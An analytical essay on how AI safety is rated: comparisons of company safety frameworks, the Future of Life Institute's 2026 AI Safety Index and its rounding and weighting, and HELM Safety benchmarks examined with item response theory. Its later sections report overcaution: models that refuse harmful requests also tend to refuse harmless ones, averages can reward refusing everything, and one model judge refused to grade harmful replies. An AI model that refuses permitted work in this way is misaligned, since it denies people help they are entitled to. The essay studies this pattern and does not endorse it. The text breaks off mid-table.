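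METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes each element briefly and lists the policies in which it is "present". A firm rule and a vague intention can both count as present. All twelve policies cover accountability and policy updates, nine cover how often to evaluate models, and eight have conditions for halting development. Seven cover capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can during tests.

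SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives graded scores instead. Its 2025 study of frontier safety frameworks assessed twelve policies against 65 criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The Future of Life Institute's index uses the same four headings. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Grades can distinguish a firm rule from a vague one, but when they are averaged, a high grade on one criterion can offset a low grade on another.

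Common criteria are still far better than leaving readers to compare twelve policies that each use different terms. METR's list shows immediately that the policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had nothing on elicitation. This omission is serious because a company that doesn't draw out its model's full capabilities could wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold. SaferAI's scoring also shows that companies could make a lot of progress using existing practices, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would score 52%, 17 points more than the leader.

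### The retreat from pausing

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the companies' policies are public, and those of Anthropic support the finding.

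Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or store a new model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to reduce the risk in other ways and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It also had to pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed the threshold without equivalent ones.

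Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, and the idea in the footnote became central. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations:

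- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

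Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. The second condition is also demanding. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did.

A model's ability to help make biological weapons no longer triggers a promised delay. Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a team design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither commitment.

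Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This worry is reasonable, but conditional promises work badly if everyone makes them. If four companies each promise to delay only once the other three do, they can all keep their promises without ever delaying.

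OpenAI changed its framework less. It still requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but since April 2025 it can lower its requirements in response to a rival's behaviour.

Whether a comparison would pick up Anthropic's retreat depends on the question in the cell:

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy have conditions for halting development? | Yes | Yes |
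| Does it commit Anthropic to a halt over biological weapons? | Yes, as a last resort | No |
| Does the commitment hold whatever competitors do? | Yes, with one exception | No |

METR's element is the first of these. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the eight companies with a tick for it. Anthropic would keep its tick under either version, though the newer version arguably fits the heading better because it has more conditions.

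A graded score would probably fall only slightly. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally, dropping from full marks to zero on one of them would lower the score by 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic could regain those points on other criteria, since version 3 also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months and public goals for improving its safeguards. SaferAI had already found in 2025 that companies generally failed to specify thresholds for pausing development, so many had few points to lose on that subject. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers knew about the retreat and still gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the highest grade of any company.

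### Policy and practice

SaferAI's scores and METR's ticks are for written policies. A company can break a good policy, or follow a bad one to the letter.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. Someone scoring the policy's text would have seen a looser rule and missed what an auditor would have noticed, that the company was now less likely to break it. The current policy calls for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work.

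Staffing can change while a policy stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A score based on the text of the Preparedness Framework would be the same whether or not the team was disbanded.

A framework's text can also change just as it becomes important. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI might have good reasons to revise rules it had never had to apply at this level, but a comparison that used only the new text could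 not show whether OpenAI had followed the rules in force when it made its decisions about Astra.

Companies sometimes do more than their policies require. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

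Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It chose to hold this model back, which anyone judging the company by its weakened pledge might not have expected. The pledge does not oblige it to hold back the next one if a careless competitor is close behind.

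## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Index tries to grade how AI companies behave as a whole, including their safety frameworks. The fourth edition, from Summer 2026, gives each of nine companies a score and a letter grade. Anthropic came first with a C+.

### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators are test results, some concern documents such as a whistleblowing policy, and others rely heavily on news reports. Most of the evidence is public, but the staff also sent the companies a survey, which five returned. The staff sorted the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain and sent the sheets to seven outside experts on AI and its governance.

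The evidence then becomes a grade in four steps:

1. Reviewers give each company one letter per domain, but only for domains within their expertise. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
2. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain.
3. It averages the six domain scores, giving each domain the same weight.
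4. It converts the result back into a letter.

The index turns 333 entries (37 indicators for nine companies) into 54 domain grades and then into nine overall grades. The individual reviewers' grades stay confidential, and the institute doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain, so nobody outside the process can work out how much any indicator counted toward a grade. For example, in the Current Harms domain, one reviewer might have relied mainly on benchmarks and another on lawsuits over deaths.

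These are the grades of the top three companies:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information Sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| **Overall** | **37** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** |

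### What a good grade can offset

Existential Safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's D+ in this category is worth 1.3 points and its B+ in Information Sharing is worth 3.3, so the two average 2.3, a C+. Information Sharing includes whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Such openness helps outsiders criticise a plan for controlling powerful AI, but it can't make up for the lack of a good plan.

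If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail. But five of the six domains would never affect the result, because Existential Safety is the lowest or joint lowest grade for every company. Meta, which has a published safety framework, would get the same F as Mistral, which has none.

Other weightings are less drastic. The scores below use the published domain letters, because the institute doesn't publish the domain scores behind them.

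| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each domain | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Domains weighted by number of indicators | 2.68 | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| Existential Safety left out | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| Existential Safety given half the weight | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| Worst domain only | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's score ranges widely, but it never falls below OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Its letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. No choice of weights can reverse that order. Nor can changing the numerical spacing between letters, although averaging ordinal grades is usually criticized for assuming a particular spacing. The only qualification is in Risk Assessment, where the institute says OpenAI leads, but the letters hide this because all three companies received a C+.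 A reader who cared about almost nothing else would put OpenAI first.

The lower ranks depend more on how the domains are weighted. Meta is fourth and Alibaba Cloud sixth, but Alibaba Cloud has the better grade for Current Harms, a C- to Meta's D-. Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if Current Harms had more than about 39% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally.

### Where one letter becomes another

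The institute rounds down when it converts scores to letter grades. In its key, a B- corresponds to 2.7 and a C+ to 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 appears on the scorecard as a C+, although it is much closer to a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C, although it is only 0.02 short of a C+.

All nine grades fit this rule, as do the eight in the Winter 2025 edition and the seven in the Summer 2025 edition. In the Summer edition, Z.ai, then listed as Zhipu AI, got an F for a score of 0.62, although a D- is worth 0.7. The table compares the published grades with the letters whose values are nearest to the scores. The last column shows the average of the six domain letters.

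| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter | Average of domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 |

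One of the institute's key findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. That finding depends on how the institute rounds grades. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades, and only Mistral would fail.

Rounding down is a reasonable choice for a safety rater, since it never credits a company with a grade it hasn't reached. But it gives a reviewer who grades lower than the others more influence over the result than one who grades higher. If five reviewers give a B- and one gives a C+, the average is 2.63 and the company gets a C+. If five give a C+ and one gives a B-, the average is 2.37 and the company still gets a C+.

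A small change in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and Alibaba 0.11, but both kept their letter grades, and the scorecard has a downward arrow for OpenAI but not for them. If four reviewers graded each domain and one of them lowered OpenAI from a B- to a C+ in one domain, its overall score would fall by 0.4 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.017, which is enough to take 2.31 below the C+ boundary. The results chapter of the institute's report calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, apparently by mistake.

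Axios reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Readers who see only these grades miss OpenAI's 0.27-point lead, which is nine times the drop that lowered its grade from a C+.

The last column of the table is lower than the published score for every company, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. Rounding down explains this too, because the institute evidently averages the domain scores before it rounds them. A domain grade of C+ can stand for any score from 2.3 up to 2.7, and an F for any score from 0 up to 0.7. If the institute rounded each domain score to the nearest letter instead of down, Z.ai's grades would allow an overall score of at most 0.82, which is less than the published 0.88.

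The hidden decimals affect the ranking. Alibaba and Z.ai have the same letter grade in five domains, and Alibaba has the higher grade in the sixth, governance, with a D- to Z.ai's F. Yet Z.ai ranks one place higher because its overall score is 0.01 higher. This is arithmetically possible, but readers can't check it from the scorecard.

### Disagreement among reviewers

A domain score of 2.0 could mean that four reviewers all gave a C, or that two gave a B and two a D. A regulator could treat the four Cs as a settled judgement that the company is mediocre, but in the second case should want to know why the reviewers disagreed.

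The panel's comments show such divisions. When grading the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, but the letter does not show how far apart the individual grades were.

The choice of reviewers could also affect comparisons between domains. If an unusually strict reviewer graded Existential Safety but not Information Sharing, every company would look worse on Existential Safety. The ranking within that domain would still be reliable if the reviewer graded all nine companies. There would be less support for the claim that Existential Safety is the industry's weakest domain, though one strict reviewer could hardly account for six Fs.

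### No evidence and bad evidence

The institute acknowledges difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Its grading scales make this harder. For Risk Assessment, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled," which describes both what a company has done to find out the risks and the risks themselves.

For DeepSeek's V4 model, the grading sheet's entry on biological and chemical risks is "Not Mentioned". DeepSeek may have run no tests, or it may have run some and not published the results. An F is a fair grade for a company that gives the public no reason to trust its model, but a buyer would respond differently to the two possibilities. The buyer can ask for the results if they exist, but otherwise somebody has to do the testing.

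Z.ai's entry shows how much can depend on disclosure. The staff found no public plan for monitoring how Z.ai uses its own models internally, but the company said in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity. If Z.ai had ignored the survey, its entry would have looked just like those of DeepSeek and Mistral, which did ignore it. The institute can't verify such answers, so a company that describes its practices generously might also gain an advantage over one that stays silent.

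Not returning the survey can count against a company twice, because returning it is itself one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. For the first time since the index began, xAI failed to return the survey, and its Information Sharing grade fell from a C to a D. The published grades don't show how much of that drop came from withholding information rather than from anything else xAI did.

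Missing results don't always make a company look worse, though. One indicator averages six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, where lower scores are better. Alibaba has no result on one of them, which tests whether attackers can manipulate AI agents, so its average of 56.3 covers the other five. Most of the other models did badly on that test, and if Alibaba had matched their median of 75.8, its average would have worsened to 59.6. Meta has no results on these tests or on the index's three other benchmark sets, so reviewers had to grade its Current Harms from the remaining indicators.

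Reviewers may have seen one company's evidence under another company's name. Alibaba didn't return the survey, but its row in the sheet on safety incidents cites a survey answer about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. The answer may belong to Z.ai, which returned the survey and has useful incident-response arrangements, according to the institute. Only 0.01 points separate the two companies, so a misplaced answer could have determined which of them ranked higher.

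### What the trend arrows compare

The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 it added two, both under Current Harms: major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, and military use of AI. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined. An arrow can therefore reflect a change in the company, the indicators or the reviewers.

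The lack of an arrow can be equally misleading. Anthropic's score moved only from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades changed:

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ |
| Governance & Accountability | B- | B |
| Information Sharing | A- | B+ |

The drop in Risk Assessment might well interest a regulator, but four small improvements elsewhere hide it in the total. The grade for Safety Frameworks rose despite Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause, which one reviewer thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers credited the framework's detailed thresholds and its provision for outside reviews, but the grade doesn't show how they weighed these strengths against the retreat.

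Anthropic's grade for Current Harms rose in the first edition that counted military use, even though reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". Press reports had linked its Claude model to the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) treated the company's first place and the reported link as a contradiction.

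If reviewers weighted the nine indicators under Current Harms equally, military use would make up 1/54 of the overall score, and getting an A on it instead of an F would raise that score by 0.07 points. Reviewers could give it much more weight, but the institute doesn't publish whether they did.

Once a company has an F, its letter grade can't show any further decline. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in Winter 2025. Researchers later estimated that its chatbot Grok had created about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including some 23,000 that depicted children. xAI's grade for Current Harms remained an F.

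The grades may also combine evidence about different models. For xAI, the Summer 2026 sheets include tests of Grok 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, evidence on privacy and watermarking for Grok 4.2, and safety benchmark results for Grok 4.3. This is defensible in a grade for a company, which is responsible for all three models, but a customer choosing one of them would need to know which evidence applies to it.

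### Averages inside averages

Four of the nine indicators under Current Harms are averages that together combine 21 results, including the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark. If every stage used equal weights, each HELM test would count for 1/5 × 1/9 × 1/6, or 1/270, of a company's overall score. A reader could not detect a mistake in one of those tests from the overall score.

The sheets seem to contain at least two problems of this kind, both in Google DeepMind's column. Its scores on the five HELM tests are 0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75, and the sheet gives their average as 0.87. That is correct only if the zero, from a test of social bias, is left out. With the zero, the average would be 0.70, close to last-placed Mistral's 0.67 instead of level with xAI's 0.87. Leaving out the zero may have been sensible, since a score of exactly zero could indicate a technical fault, but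 the sheet doesn't mention the omission.

The other problem is in the scores for AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Google DeepMind's model scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in all four areas, but its average appears as 0.77. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, however they are weighted, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

These slips probably had little effect on the final grade, because even a full letter's difference in Current Harms would change an overall score by only 0.17. The institute also tells readers to treat benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". Readers can find both slips in the full report, which includes the grading sheets, but not from the C for Current Harms alone.

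### Reasons for the design

The institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and hopes to counter this by making companies' practices "visible and comparable, creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A 125-page collection of evidence about nine companies would put much less pressure on them without grades that journalists can report.

Companies seem to respond to the index, at least sometimes. In Winter 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already shared details of their whistleblowing policies through the survey. The index may not have caused these changes, and xAI moved in the opposite direction, but the index gives companies a specific list of things to improve.

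Relying on expert judgement is also well justified, because no formula can determine how many refused jailbreaks a whistleblowing policy is worth. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can stop former staff from criticising it. A fixed formula based on the policy's text would have given Meta credit for protections that its conduct undermined. The grading sheets also explain how Chinese regulation works, so that reviewers can judge Chinese companies in their own legal setting.

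Discretion makes the grading less consistent, and the institute acknowledges this tension. It also lists other limitations. It assumes that companies' official statements are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. The panel doesn't have expertise in every relevant subject. Benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate current harms, such as those to users' mental health.

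The index suits its main purpose better than some other uses. A journalist can use it to report that Anthropic came first among companies that all did poorly, but a business can't infer from it that Anthropic's latest model is safe to deploy to customers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

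### Publishing the spread

The institute could keep its simple grades and publish much more of the data behind them. For each of the 54 domain grades, it could give the unrounded score, the number of reviewers, and the highest and lowest letter grades. These 216 short entries would fit on a page or two. Readers could then tell a unanimous C from a split between B and D.

One objection to publishing the range of reviewers' grades is confidentiality. Reviewers may be more candid if companies can't identify who gave them an F, especially if they want those companies to cooperate with their research. A range without names would protect reviewers fairly well when six or seven people graded a domain. With only two or three, a company might guess who gave which grade, so the institute could instead publish only the average gap between reviewers across several domains.

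The institute could also recompute the index seven times, leaving out one reviewer each time, without revealing any individual grade. If OpenAI's grade switched between C and C+ depending on which reviewer was left out, the scorecard could show "C/C+" and drop the arrow. Z.ai and Alibaba would very likely swap places in some versions, and if they did, they should share fifth place.

Alternative weightings would show how much the result depends on the reader's priorities. The reweighted scores above suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google DeepMind hardly depends on those priorities, but that its grade could range from a C to a B- even without the worst-domain rule. Weights within each domain are harder to vary because reviewers never grade the indicators separately. The grading sheets already invite reviewers to explain how they weighted the indicators. If the institute required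 these explanations and published them anonymously, readers could at least see whether military use had counted for a tenth of a Current Harms grade or half of it.

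## HELM Safety and averages of safety benchmarks

The AI Safety Index takes five of its test results from HELM Safety, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). HELM Safety's own leaderboard ranks models by the mean of these five results. Each result is already an average over at least a hundred prompts, so the mean can hide differences between benchmarks and between prompts in the same benchmark.

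### Five benchmarks and their mean

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses benchmarks chosen to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The prompt counts below are for version 1.17.0 and come from Stanford AIMS's pages *BBQ*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
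| BBQ | 999 | Whether a model avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions about social groups |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Whether it refuses blunt requests involving severe harm |
| HarmBench | 400 | Whether it refuses harmful requests, from cybercrime to copyright violations |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Whether it resists prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies |
| XSTest | 450 | Whether it answers harmless prompts that sound dangerous and refuses harmful lookalikes |

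HELM scores BBQ by the share of correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each reply, and HELM averages their grades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a poor judge because it often refused to grade harmful replies. HELM then puts all five scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and averages them with equal weight.

HELM Safety improved on what buyers and researchers had in 2024. Developers who published safety results mostly chose their own tests, and Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks had been used on leading models. HELM Safety ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models and published the results for each benchmark as well as the mean.

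The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected these scores in November 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
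| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Grok-4's mean score is 0.84, but it scores only 0.40 on HarmBench. HarmBench has a fifth of the weight in the mean but accounts for four fifths of the gap between GPT-5's mean and Grok-4's, because the two models hardly differ on the other benchmarks.

### A model's ability and a prompt's difficulty

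Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way to check whether one number can stand for many answers. It treats each AI model as a candidate and each prompt as an exam question, or item. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability, for example at refusing harmful requests.
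- b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals b passes half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability.

Here are three invented prompts and two models, one with an ability of 0 and the other with an ability of 1:

| Prompt | b | a | Chance of passing at θ = 0 | Chance of passing at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful request | −3 | 1 | 95% | 98% |
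| Well-disguised harmful request | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Ambiguous request that judges grade erratically | 0.5 | 0.2 | 48% | 52% |

Only the disguised request separates the two models well. Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit a table of which models passed which items.

The formula assumes that only one ability, θ, matters. If that is right, two models with the same θ have the same chance as each other on any given item, whatever its subject, and reporting only θ loses little. Other versions give each model several abilities, such as one for cybercrime and one for misinformation. When those versions predict responses much better, models with the same overall score probably differ in ways the score doesn't show.

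### Three benchmarks near their ceiling

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HELM Safety measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used results for 81 models and counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade. Four of the five benchmarks looked like plausible measures of this tendency, but on three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful prompts in XSTest), the average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94.

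Benchmarks like these are saturated, meaning nearly every model passes nearly every item. Their items resemble the blunt request in the table above. In item response theory, the information an item gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. For the model with an ability of 0, the disguised request gives 17 times as much information as the blunt one. Saturated benchmarks add about the same amount to every model's mean score, so including them shrinks the differences between models.

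HarmBench's pass rate was 0.67, so Stewart and colleagues could still analyse it item by item. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated too, without defining the term. The disagreement may depend on which models are being compared, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score almost the same on HarmBench but both score far higher than Grok-4.

A saturated benchmark can still expose a problem. The requests in SimpleSafetyTests are so obviously harmful that Kaiyom and colleagues treated any failure as significant. In 2024, both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B complied with a request for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. Such a test could serve as a minimum standard long after it stops being useful for ranking models.

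Kaiyom and colleagues saw early signs of saturation in 2024 and called for harder benchmarks. HELM Safety is unlikely to add them. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations.

### What one HarmBench score combines

Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 "contextual" requests that come with a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Five times, they hid a different fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each model predicted the hidden ones.

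The main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Lower values are better. A forecast that gives a pass a 90% chance scores 0.11 if the pass happens and 2.30 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake raises the average a lot. The last column below converts each log-loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the forecasts gave to the actual result.

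| Basis of the forecast | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate of 67% only | 0.634 | 53% |
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

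The two-parameter model's 0.470 overstates the evidence against a single ability. The model in the row beneath is a restricted version of the same formula, so the two-parameter model should fit the training data at least as well. It fits much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure missed the best parameter values. The fairer comparison is 0.322 against 0.258, in which the model with three abilities did better all five times, though by a modest margin.

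The copyright items explain a good part of this improvement. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. That improvement also appeared all five times, but they don't think it establishes two distinct attributes.

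The 100 copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench, and therefore 5% of the HELM Safety mean, while the 56 items on chemical and biological harm make up 2.8%. Suppose one model passes all 100 copyright items and 180 of the other 300, and another passes 10 copyright items and 270 of the others. Both score 0.70 on HarmBench, but the first complied with 120 requests unrelated to copyright and the second with 30.

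A single ability is still useful for predicting a model's responses. Stanford AIMS fitted the equal-discrimination version to HarmBench and tested it on hidden responses. Given one response that passed and one that failed, it assigned the higher chance of passing to the one that passed 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in prompt difficulty, but the model's overall ability clearly contributes too.

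### Matching models from different developers

If HarmBench measured one ability, two equally able models should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands of ability and checked, for each item, whether one developer's models passed more often than the other's within the same band. A gap counted as real only if it exceeded the largest gap in 95% of 5,000 simulations in which the developer made no difference.

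Thirteen items crossed that threshold when models were matched on a single ability, but only one did when they were matched on separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests. Averaging can produce this pattern. If an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model have the same total score, but one is better on copyright requests and the other on direct requests, they will differ on many items, and each of those items will seem to favour one developer.

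The drop from 13 to one is weaker evidence than it appears. Stewart and colleagues estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were testing, so those estimates could have absorbed real differences between the developers. The groups were small, and models from one company aren't independent candidates because they share training methods. The poor fit behind the 0.470 may also have weakened the matching on a single ability.

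Some caveats apply to the whole study. Two language models classified responses as refusals or not, and the strict pass mark discarded the middle grades. Stewart and colleagues analysed HELM's version of HarmBench, which differs from the original. Another set of models might also show a different structure.

### Three abilities across eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. To compare whole benchmarks, they used the 134 models with complete scores. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

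| Factor | Benchmarks | Who or what grades the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so a buyer who knows how readily a model refuses harmful requests can infer almost nothing about whether it repeats popular falsehoods. Strictness and contextual harm were more strongly correlated, at 0.65.

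The factors closely match the grading methods. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither grouped with HarmBench, and neither uses a language model for grading. Part of the separation could therefore come from the graders. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't treat the factor names as established attributes. They say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data, but they are much more confident that one is too few.

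Reporting three results needn't take more testing than reporting one. For each factor, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked 25 informative items and used them to rank models not used in the selection. These rankings correlated with rankings from the full benchmarks at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Together, the three short tests used under 2% of the suite.

### When refusing everything pays

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Ability on this benchmark correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. So models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, and when the two kinds of test are averaged, a high score on one partly offsets a low score on the other.

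An average can also reward a model for refusing everything. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard tests the opposite. Suppose a careful model refuses 80% of the harmful requests on all five and answers 90% of the harmless ones:

| Score | Careful model | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five refusal benchmarks | 80 | 100 |
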